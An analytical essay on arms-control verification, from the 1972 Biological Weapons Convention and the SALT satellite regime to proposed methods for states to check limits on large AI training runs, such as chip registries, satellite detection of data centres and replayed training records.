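The Soviet Union proposed its own treaty in September 1969, covering chemical and biological weapons together. It relied on each country to police itself and, like the British draft, did not include routine inspections. For the next year and a half the two sides disagreed about whether to ban the weapons together or separately.

On 30 March 1971 the Soviet Union presented a draft that covered only biological weapons and toxins. *Germ warfare pact nearer* (1971), a report in The Press that August, described this as a sudden change of policy. *Shift in Soviet CBW Arms Control Position at Geneva*, a memo Michael Guhin wrote for Nixon's national security adviser on the day the draft was presented, offered a partial explanation. A Soviet ambassador had hinted that Moscow might change its position once the United States ratified the Geneva Protocol of 1925, and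 the Soviet government apparently assumed that this would happen soon. This was an American reading of Soviet motives, and ratification took almost four more years. But neither the hint nor Guhin's explanation involved a new way of detecting violations.

That spring Henry Kissinger told Nixon, in *Negotiation of a Convention Banning Biological Weapons*, why the government could accept a treaty without inspections. He wrote that effective inspections would have to be extremely intrusive "to us as well as to the USSR", and that biological weapons were of questionable use. All the agencies therefore considered complaint procedures "the only attainable system and hence adequate for these particular weapons". Kissinger added that the treaty would hold other countries to a policy the United States had already adopted, a point Iklé later made to senators.

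The word "hence" shows that American officials accepted what they could get because they expected to lose little if the treaty failed. A government that feared Soviet cheating would have worked out how much checking it needed and rejected the treaty if that was unattainable. The lack of inspections was also partly a choice, because American officials objected to admitting Soviet inspectors, and better detection methods would not have removed that objection.

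The US government was more worried about tear gas than about verification. Secretary of State William Rogers told Nixon in a memo that the United States would firmly reject clauses implying that the Geneva Protocol banned tear gas and herbicides in war, and that this dispute might delay the negotiations. He did not mention verification in the memo.

The two sides resolved their differences within months. On 5 August 1971 the United States and seven Soviet-bloc countries submitted texts that were identical apart from the title (Office of the Historian, *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, and Stockpiling*, 1971). Governments began signing the convention on 10 April 1972. President Gerald Ford signed the American ratification on 22 January 1975 (Office of the Historian, *Editorial Note*), and the treaty took effect that March.

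The archive's logs of two taped conversations on the day of the signing do not confirm that Nixon privately called the convention a "jackass treaty", as popular histories often report. In the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-13* (1972), Nixon and Kissinger discussed the ceremony, relations with Moscow and the war in Vietnam. In the Miller Center's *Conversation No. 705-15* (1972), Nixon and his chief of staff, H.R. Haldeman, touched on the treaty's significance. The logs list only topics, so they do not show whether Nixon thought the treaty important. Even a confirmed quote would be weaker evidence than Kissinger's memo, which gives the agencies' reasons.

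### The same officials and chemical weapons

The Nixon administration was much more careful about verification when it considered banning chemical weapons, as summaries in another part of the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* show. In 1972, a few months after the biological treaty opened for signature, Nixon ordered a review of the American position, which was to focus on methods of verification, how well they would work and whether the United States could accept them.

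Several agencies favored banning the production and transfer of chemical weapons while leaving existing stockpiles alone. Kissinger wrote "How could we monitor?" next to that option, and his staff had to prepare an answer. Nixon's science adviser opposed any limits on production or stockpiles because he wanted the United States to be able to retaliate with gas.

Secret nerve gas plants and secret germ weapons plants are both hard to tell from legitimate factories. The main difference was that the United States had more to lose from a ban on chemical weapons. It had about 30,000 tons of mustard and nerve agents in 1969, and its intelligence agencies believed that Soviet plans for a general nuclear war assigned chemical warheads to about a third of the Soviet army's tactical missiles and rockets. The comparison is imperfect because chemical plants are also more numerous and a chemical ban would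 affect a larger industry. But it supports the view that the more valuable a weapon was, the more officials cared about verification.

### The checks in the treaty

Under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention, the parties agree to consult one another about any problems. Article VI allows a party that believes another has broken the treaty to complain to the UN Security Council, with whatever evidence it has. It also requires all parties to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts.

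The original British draft would have let a country that said it had been attacked with germs ask the UN Secretary-General to investigate without the Security Council's approval. The 1972 text left that out, so any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation of itself or an ally. Governments partly filled the gap outside the treaty. In 1988, according to The Trench's *Meaning of Emergency Assistance* (2018), the Security Council and General Assembly endorsed a way for the Secretary-General to investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. But investigating an attack does not help to find a secret laboratory whose weapons nobody has used. Later attempts to add inspections to the treaty failed.

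Russia made the first complaint under Article VI in 2022, 47 years after the convention took effect. It accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological laboratories. In the UN Security Council, only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained.

Each party also had to destroy its weapons or convert them to peaceful purposes within nine months of the treaty taking effect. In *United States Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention*, Brent Scowcroft described to Ford how the United States could show that it had met the deadline. Federal agencies would certify their compliance to the president, who would then declare that the country had complied. The treaty gave governments few other ways to show compliance, even though a government that had kept its weapons could make the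 same declaration.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s, and it expanded the work when it joined the convention. The fullest account, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, draws on interviews with former Soviet scientists and documents from the Communist Party's Central Committee. It describes Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organisation that the government created within about two years of signing the treaty. Biopreparat hid a project, code-named Ferment, to make more dangerous pathogens through genetic engineering. Including the military's own laboratories, the programme employed tens of thousands of people at dozens of sites.

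In April 1979 anthrax spores leaked from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a Defense Intelligence Agency booklet from the 1980s, accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention by keeping an offensive programme. But the United States did not take a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

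Western governments learned much more in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992, as Russia's president, that the military had caused it. He also acknowledged that the country had continued its offensive programme after joining the treaty.

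American officials were right that they could not detect violations by themselves, but they underestimated the importance of biological weapons. They based their doubts about the weapons' usefulness on the germs of the 1960s. In the early 1970s, scientists learned to transfer genes between organisms, and Soviet laboratories went on to develop bacteria that resisted several antibiotics. Nobody used these weapons in a war, so the Soviet violation did not lead to an American military defeat, but it exposed Americans to a much larger danger than the one officials had discussed when they accepted the treaty.

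### Why Moscow violated the treaty

One explanation is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating too. Some former Soviet biologists have said that intelligence officers told them this, and that they saw no other reason for a treaty without verification. American spies may have encouraged the belief. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, wrote that double agents fed Moscow false information about a secret American biological programme around the time Nixon ended the real one.

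This explanation calls for caution. Scientists who worked on illegal weapons have an interest in saying they believed the other side was doing the same, and their superiors may have told them things the Politburo did not believe. The Soviet programme also began decades before the treaty, so it did not begin as a response to American cheating.

Leitenberg and Zilinskas describe how leading Soviet biologists, notably Yuri Ovchinnikov of the Academy of Sciences, promoted the military uses of genetic engineering. Soviet genetics had fallen behind after Stalin's government suppressed it, and weapons work was a way to get money, equipment and political support for the field. Generals gained new weapons and were unlikely to be caught, because the treaty had no verification.

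These explanations are compatible. Scientists and officers who wanted the programme could have defended it more easily if leaders believed that the United States had one too. Inspections might have weakened that defence by letting the Americans prove that they had stopped. Honest governments need verification to reassure suspicious rivals as well as to protect themselves against cheats.

The realistic alternative to an unverified treaty in 1971 was probably no treaty, rather than a verified one. The Soviet Union was planning to expand its programme and would almost certainly have refused inspections thorough enough to find it, and Kissinger's memo shows that the United States did not want such inspections either. Without a treaty, the Soviet programme would probably still have gone ahead.

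### Two lessons for AI

Supporters of AI red lines cite the convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as proof that rivals can cooperate despite deep mistrust. Critics reply that the convention is a poor example because one of the rivals was lying. Organisers of the red lines campaign acknowledge this problem and say it is why they ask for verification and enforcement.

The supporters are right that governments can conclude a treaty without verification, though, as the critics say, such a treaty may not stop a determined violator. The supporters' point matters more for deciding whether missing verification prevented an AI treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union knew they faced a severe verification problem, yet they signed within about a year of agreeing to ban biological weapons separately from chemical weapons. A severe verification problem is therefore not enough to prevent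 a treaty.

However, governments in 2026 know what happened after 1972. An American official asked to sign an unverified ban on dangerous AI can cite Biopreparat, which Nixon's advisers could not do. The failure of one unverified treaty can make governments less willing to sign another.

A ban on advanced AI would also require a larger sacrifice than the ban on biological weapons did. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, compares the risk from AI development with the risks from nuclear and biological weapons, but the economic benefits that countries might forgo with the costs of environmental regulation. Nixon gave up a programme that cost $36 million a year and had almost no civilian customers. A government that limited the training of its best AI models would restrict one of its most valuable industries.

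The American argument for signing in 1971 worked because the United States had already given up biological weapons and would not rebuild them even if the Soviets cheated. The same argument works for a ban on letting AI make launch decisions, if a government already intends to leave those decisions to humans. But neither the United States nor China has unilaterally stopped training more capable models. Before agreeing to ban such training, each would have to weigh the risk of obeying the treaty while its rival cheated against continuing to compete, which Nixon's officials never had to do.

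## When the lack of verification stops an agreement

In 1971 Henry Kissinger recommended banning germ weapons even though nobody could check compliance, but a year later he wanted to know how anyone could monitor a ban on making chemical weapons. These positions are consistent if the verification a government needs depends on how much a cheater would gain.

### How much detection is enough

Suppose a government is thinking about breaking a treaty in secret. It gains G if it succeeds and loses L if the other parties catch it in time to respond. If the probability that they catch it in time is p, the violation does not pay when the expected loss is larger than the expected gain:

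pL > (1 − p)G

Solving for p gives the minimum chance of detection that deters cheating:

p > G/(G + L)

For a weapon of little use, where G = 1 and L = 9, the chance of detection has to exceed 0.1, which a few spies and the risk of a defector might provide. For a weapon that could decide a war, where G = 9 and L = 1, it has to exceed 0.9. Governments can therefore ban weapons they hardly want with very little verification, but they need a great deal to ban weapons they value highly. This helps explain why nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight (Uppsala University, 2026).

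L depends on how the other parties would respond to a violation. If a cheater expects no punishment, as the Soviet Union could because of its Security Council veto, L is close to zero and even excellent detection will not deter the cheater.

Trust matters because governments have to guess each other's G and L. Two officials may agree that a monitoring system has a 50% chance of catching a violation but disagree about whether that is enough. An official who thinks the rival's G is 1 and L is 9 will consider the system more than adequate, while one who thinks G is 9 and L is 1 will consider it useless.

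Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favors arms control for AI partly because it intends to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. Anyone who believes this will demand near-certain detection. By contrast, Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, concludes from nuclear history that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking.

### When inspections endanger the inspected country

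In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain that governments often refuse inspections that would help detect cheating because the inspections could also expose their military weaknesses. An inspector who checks a military base for banned missiles, for example, may also learn how to attack it. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

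In their mathematical model, these requirements set a minimum and a maximum level of openness. The minimum is higher when a cheater could arm quickly or gain a lot. For example, a few hidden nuclear weapons matter more under a total ban than under a limit of 100. The maximum is lower when other secrets are kept near the banned item. Suppose deterring cheating requires a 70% chance of detection, but inspections with more than a 50% chance of detecting it would expose a country's air defences. No level of inspection would then work, even if both governments wanted the treaty.

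In the model, the two sides could always reach a deal if inspections exposed nothing else of military value, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspected side would lose nothing by becoming more open. But in the model, both sides would also rather not arm. Advanced AI earns money and speeds up research as well, so two governments might prefer to keep building it even if inspections were harmless.

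Coe and Vaynman discuss the case of Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The office that concealed those programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Recordings show Saddam and senior officials discussing whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so safer inspections might not have settled the dispute for good. Still, a government may refuse inspectors for a real security reason that outsiders mistake for an excuse.

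Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and were hard to hide, so spies and newspapers could provide enough evidence of compliance. Civilian aircraft were easy to convert into bombers, so a limit on bombers would have required inspectors. Britain objected because inspections would reveal how small its military stocks were, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

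American and Soviet officials also understood the problem. In a 1951 estimate, the CIA warned that more thorough inspections would leave less room for Soviet concealment but expose more American secrets. A demand for verification can also be insincere. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman report that American negotiators sometimes proposed inspections their own government would not have considered safe, expecting the Soviet Union to refuse and take the blame.

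In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" for a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it could not accept them itself. Later in the decade it proposed continuous access to a single production facility, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their generals were resisting inspections largely to hide waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman attribute the 1987 INF Treaty to the resulting drop in the security risk of inspections. Chris McGuire's explanation is that Mikhail Gorbachev could no longer afford the arms race. The two explanations are compatible, since a leader who needs a deal has more reason to overrule his generals.

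The arms races in these cases account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the cases are important. However, the figure doesn't measure how much of that spending safer inspections would have prevented.

### Why dual-use technology is harder to control

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that this trade-off depends on how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and industries use it. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors have to look more closely. Inspection is riskier when the technology is widely used, because inspectors see more that has nothing to do with the treaty.

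They classified 24 military technologies, some of which changed category over time, and examined attempts to control them.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military version easy to recognise** | Best prospects: long-range missiles after 1970 | Modest prospects, usually with little or no inspection: warships |
| **Military version hard to recognise** | Modest prospects, usually with close inspection: nuclear fuel production | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, drones, satellites after 1970 |

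Anti-satellite weapons fall in the dead zone, and three rounds of talks on them between 1978 and 1989 produced no agreement. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the United States struggled to prove that the shuttle was not a weapon. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that sharing the information needed to check compliance could create an unacceptable risk.

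Civilian and military nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, because the same plant can make fuel for a power station or a bomb. But nuclear technology has few other uses, so an inspector at an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why so many countries accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1967 West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would assure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

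The Biological Weapons Convention banned biological weapons even though biotechnology belongs in the dead zone, the worst category for reaching an agreement. Vaynman and Volpe count this in favor of their theory because verification problems left the treaty flawed. But it also shows that governments can reach an agreement in the dead zone if they expect to gain little from the weapon. The classification does not measure how much governments want a weapon, and Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines the outcome.

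They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and noted that most of these would be widely used and hard to tell apart. General-purpose AI models fit that description well. The large data centres used to train them are easier to find, but it is hard to tell from outside what they are computing.

### How satellites shaped the SALT agreements

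In 1964, the United States proposed a freeze on missiles, with extensive inspections to verify it. The Soviet Union rejected the inspections, and American officials privately did not want Soviet inspectors in American factories either. Eight years later, the two countries agreed to limit missiles without inspections. According to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, which reproduces a State Department account, "intensive research" had gone into finding ways to verify an agreement without entering the other side's territory.

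Article V of *SALT I* (1972) had each country check the other's compliance using its own national technical means, mainly satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring and not to deliberately conceal anything to impede it. These promises made satellites more useful without requiring either country to admit inspectors to its military bases.

The negotiators also chose limits that satellites could check. The parties agreed not to start building more "fixed, land-based" launchers for intercontinental missiles (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*). Satellites can spot a missile silo because it is large, stays in place and takes months to build, while a missile can be hidden in a warehouse. The *SALT II Treaty* of 1979 again counted launchers, for land-based missiles with a range of more than 5,500 kilometres.

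Even silos were not always easy to interpret. The Heritage Foundation lists special-purpose silos among the alleged Soviet violations of SALT I. The Soviet Union said they were launch-control centres, and a photograph of the construction could not show whether this was true.

Launchers were also an imperfect measure of the danger, because warheads do the damage. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the United States was concentrating on fitting several warheads to each missile, which SALT I allowed. Under SALT II, once a country had tested a type of missile with several warheads, every launcher of that type counted as carrying them. This rule suggests that verification was not the only reason SALT I left warheads out, which fits McGuire's account.

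A compute threshold for AI has a similar weakness, because better algorithms get more capability from each chip, much as engineers fitted more warheads onto each missile.

Scholars disagree about why SALT succeeded when the freeze had failed. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to recognise. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its military and space programmes, but by the end of the decade it was putting its missiles in silos. A freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, but the balance of power had changed by the time of SALT. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to contain challenges to their joint dominance. Satellites may not have been the main reason for SALT, but they clearly influenced what it limited.

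### How long a pause in AI development could last

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a pause in AI development. In its economic model, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving their AI but continue safety research. Either could secretly resume development. If the other finds out in time, it resumes too, and the two are back in a race.

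Gan assigns each country a value of 2.5 for a successful pause, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1.0 for a race. Compared with a successful pause, a cheater gains 0.7 if it goes undetected and loses 1.5 if the other country catches it. The minimum chance of detection needed to remove the expected gain from cheating is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

This percentage stays the same throughout the pause, but the time available to detect a violation shrinks. Both countries continue to accumulate computing power, which doubles every six months in the model, so a secret project that starts later advances faster. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader, but after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Finding a violation in half the time requires about twice as much monitoring.

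Monitoring also costs money. At the start, enough monitoring costs each country 0.86 on the same scale, less than the 1.5 that each gains by avoiding a race. The cost equals the gain after 18.9 months and reaches 1.8 after two years, when neither country would agree to pay it. The next table shows how the break-even time changes with the assumptions, for a pause planned to last 36 months.

| Assumption | Last month in which the pause is worthwhile |
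|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8, the end of the period the model covers |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| A country needs two months to respond to a violation | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but is still six months behind | Never worthwhile |

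Gan chose the values for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The baseline also favors the agreement. With a 32% chance of detection, about two in three violations would go undetected, which a cautious government would find alarming. Gan assumes that monitoring never produces a false alarm, and counts its price but not the risk that it exposes secrets, which is the main obstacle in Coe and Vaynman's theory.

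The result also depends on whether a country would respond to cheating. Gan tried a version in which a full-speed race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. For the first six months of the pause, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart the race, so its threat to do so isn't believable and no amount of monitoring deters the follower. In this version, the pause is workable only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Extreme danger gives both countries a strong reason to agree, but it can also make them unwilling to punish a violation.

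### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, considers an agreement that requires the United States and China to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other country monitor it.

To check this, monitors might want records of how many chips a data centre has and how heavily they are used. The same records could show how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers in a crisis. AI tools that are better at spotting a hidden training run would also be better at extracting these secrets, including from old records that seemed harmless when the monitors collected them.

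A government that fears monitoring will be used for spying will share less, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement can cite this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, as critics of a nuclear test ban did by stressing that a country might muffle an underground explosion. Stricter checks require more access, which revives the fear of spying. A technically better monitoring system could therefore make an agreement less likely.

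Daley proposes letting the inspected side check exactly what monitors collect, keep and pass on, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could make rules credible without exposing governments' or companies' secrets. No AI agreement exists that could test either view. But the feedback Daley describes is not inevitable, because the missile sensor in the INF talks gave each side useful evidence while revealing less than the inspections first proposed would have.

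Daley also assumes that both countries want some warning of what the other is doing. If the leading country expects a lasting monopoly on the most powerful AI, warning its rival would only weaken that advantage, and better monitoring would give the leading country no reason to take part.

### When the technical explanation would be right

Technology determines how likely monitors are to detect a violation and what else they learn. How likely detection has to be depends on political factors, such as how much governments want what the agreement forbids, what they would do to a cheater and how far they trust each other. The same satellites may therefore be good enough when relations are improving and inadequate a few years later if relations have worsened.

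Missing verification prevented an AI treaty only if four conditions held. First, Washington and Beijing both wanted a limit on AI if each could be certain that the other would obey it. Second, cheating was so rewarding, or so hard to punish, that their own satellites and spies could not deter it. Third, any inspections that could deter it would have exposed secrets that at least one of them valued more than the treaty. Fourth, no narrower limit was both easier to check and still worth having. If all four held, a method of inspection that exposed fewer secrets could produce an agreement.

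These conditions do not hold for a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons if neither government wants to do that anyway, because cheating would bring little benefit. They are more likely to hold for a limit on training the most capable models. China's refusal to give outsiders access to model weights, as Chatham House describes it, fits the condition about secrets. The condition that both governments want the limit is doubtful. The American government rejected global governance of AI outright, and a country that expects a decisive advantage from winning the race has less reason to want any limit. That expectation also makes cheating more attractive, so governments would need the strictest verification when they least wanted a treaty.

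## What can be verified about AI and what stands in the way

Governments could start checking a limit on very large AI training runs within about a year if they let foreign inspectors into their data centres. Most of the unfinished research is about how inspectors with less access could tell whether a rival is obeying the limit, without learning how its models work. Bans on what AI systems can do, or on how they behave, are harder to check, and some have no reliable test.

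Suppose the United States and China agree to declare in advance every training run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), inspectors would have to confirm that declared runs happened as described and followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that no large data centres are hidden. A country that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks, so the system is only about as reliable as that check.

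The published assessments broadly agree on which methods are ready, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the same few researchers worked on several of them. Aaron Scher, who led the draft treaty on superintelligence, also wrote *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* with Lisa Thiergart. Scher and Mauricio Baker then took part in the expert roundtable behind the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025).

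Scher and Thiergart rated a method's feasibility as high if they knew of no major technical hurdle, and as medium if it needed innovations that fewer than 200 experts could probably make in a year. Their time estimates assume that governments want an agreement as urgently as the United States wanted to respond to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of the estimates.

### Counting the chips

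A few companies make nearly all advanced AI chips, so governments could track new chips fairly easily. TSMC alone produces about 90% of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Inspectors could register each chip at the factory, record every sale, count a random sample at each data centre and install cameras to show whether anyone removes chips. Scher and Thiergart think governments could set up a registry and begin counting chips in less than a year.

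Chips that companies have already sold are harder to account for. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing would still leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

Chips could also report their own location. A server sends a chip a coded challenge, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from less than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if the key stays secret, and Scher and Thiergart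 doubt that existing chips could protect the key from the most capable governments.

A registry would reveal a country's total computing power as well as whether it is complying, and a list of sites could help an enemy choose military targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

### Finding undeclared data centres

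Satellites can photograph large data centres without anyone's permission. They work well for sites that use more than about 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much worse below this size. They could not rule out that a government could hide a site with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Their 10,000-chip figure rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

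Whether this is good enough depends on the compute threshold. Ten thousand H100 chips running at half speed perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would take almost four months to reach 10²⁶ operations, which gives spies and whistleblowers some time to notice. But they would reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in just over a day.

Better algorithms make hidden sites harder to find. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a capability that takes 20,000 chips today will take fewer than 100 in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the other checks do. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory, so that few are available for a secret site.

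Electricity records could supplement satellite images, but power companies would have to cooperate, and the records would also reveal how much power factories and other large customers use. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often such records would lead to false alarms.

### Recording what the chips did

Inspectors who know how many chips a site has can calculate the most work it could have done. If N chips each perform r operations a second for t seconds, and the developer accounts for a share a of the total, the unexplained work is:

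U = (1 − a) × N × r × t

If U, the computing capacity left unaccounted for, is below the threshold, the site could not have carried out a secret run above it. A site with 50,000 H100s running at half speed, assumed to be the practical maximum, could perform about 3.9 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. To rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations, the developer would have to account for about three-quarters of that total.

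But one run might use spare capacity at several sites, so inspectors would also have to add up the unexplained work across the country. A country with a million such chips could leave only about 1.3% of their work unexplained.

The developer's records might be false, so inspectors would repeat parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and settings used between them. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training from the copy saved at the start of each, and compare the result with the next copy.

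Random checks are efficient. If 5% of the segments are false and inspectors repeat 50 of them, the chance of choosing at least one false segment is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. In a run with thousands of segments, repeating 50 would take a small fraction of the original compute. But the calculation assumes that repeating a false segment always exposes it. Baker and colleagues list better tests for forged records among the unsolved research problems.

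These records contain a company's most valuable secrets, including the model weights, which Chatham House says China cannot let outsiders see. One solution is a small data centre that both sides trust. The inspecting side would supply and guard the computers, while the inspected side would control what information left the building, perhaps only the word "pass" or "fail". Scher and Thiergart estimate that a method for repeating declared training would take one to five years to develop, and the trusted data centre one to six.

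### Watching the chips from outside

Sensors that measure power use and network traffic would reveal less. Ansari reports that, in cooperative conditions, classifiers using such measurements have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. But nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who disguise their work.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about dividing a data centre's chips into small groups with slow connections between them. Each group could still answer users' questions, but the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the wiring without reading any code. The method would take one to two years to develop, and it may not work for long because researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections.

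A more ambitious design, the Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee (FlexHEG), puts a secure processor next to each AI chip inside a tamper-proof box. The processor could record what the chip does or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Scher and Thiergart estimate that this would take two to five years.

Meters inside the chips would take longer. Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to reach enough of the world's chips. Baker and colleagues warn that if the security features in existing chips prove too weak, governments might have to replace millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

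Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed even more widely about hardware that governments could use to check each other. The most optimistic expected production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was totally impossible. The inspected government would have the chips in its own buildings, where its engineers could attack them physically. Ansari argues that the hardware does not need to survive every attack if inspectors can detect tampering afterwards, which is closer to how nuclear inspectors work.

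### Inspecting sites and interviewing staff

Inspections need no new technology. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that regulators have stationed full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. It also lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But no state has ever demanded such an inspection, so a legal right to inspect may be less useful than it looks.

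Inspectors might also learn how a site protects its models, or secretly collect other information. In nuclear arms control, the inspected country reduced this risk by escorting inspectors everywhere.

Large training projects have many potential witnesses. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and interviews among the verification methods closest to ready. They do not know how well these would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Projects will have fewer witnesses as AI takes over more of the engineering.

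Governments could encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher suggests similar rewards for AI whistleblowers, with asylum for their families. Whistleblowers might also disclose trade secrets, so Baker and colleagues would limit reports to a narrow, agreed range of subjects and keep them private.

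The table compares the main methods. Ansari rated 20 hardware-related mechanisms on a four-step scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development (R&D), and speculative.

| Method | What it observes | What else it may reveal | Scher and Thiergart | Ansari | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Owner and location of each chip | Total computing power | High; under 1 year | Near-term | Chips already sold |
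| Location signals | Approximate position of a chip | Location of sensitive sites | High; 2–4 years | Near-term; R&D for strong protection | Theft of the chip's key |
| Satellite images | Large buildings and their heat | Little that states do not already collect | High; under 1 year | Not rated separately | Small or hidden sites |
| Repeating declared training | Whether records match the training | Weights, code and data, unless protected | Medium; 1–5 years | R&D | Forged records |
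| Slow links between groups of chips | Wiring and network equipment | Layout of the data centre | High; 1–2 years | Near-term for external limits; speculative for limits built into chips | Better training over slow links |
| FlexHEG | Activity of each chip | Little, if the design works | Medium; 2–5 years | R&D | Attacks by states |
| On-site inspection | Chips and equipment | Security arrangements | High; under 1 year | Currently deployable | Access and the number of inspectors |
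| Interviews and human intelligence | What staff know | Trade and state secrets | High; under 1 year | Outside the study | Loyalty and fear |

Ansari finds that most of the mature methods monitor cooperative companies or restrict sales. Treaties need methods that can check a hostile state without exposing its secrets, and those still require years of research. Ansari also warns that time is limited, because chips will be harder to track once more countries can make advanced ones.

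Scher and Thiergart draw a more optimistic conclusion from much the same evidence. They argue that access can often substitute for technology, since an inspector who can enter a data centre and read its code does not need a secure processor beside every chip. Both conclusions can be right, because the mature methods are enough to start checking a limit on very large training runs, but only between governments willing to give each other extensive access.

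### Uses and military systems

Inspectors would have little to photograph or count when checking a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty measured neutrons from warheads to tell the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no comparable measurement that experts on both sides would accept.

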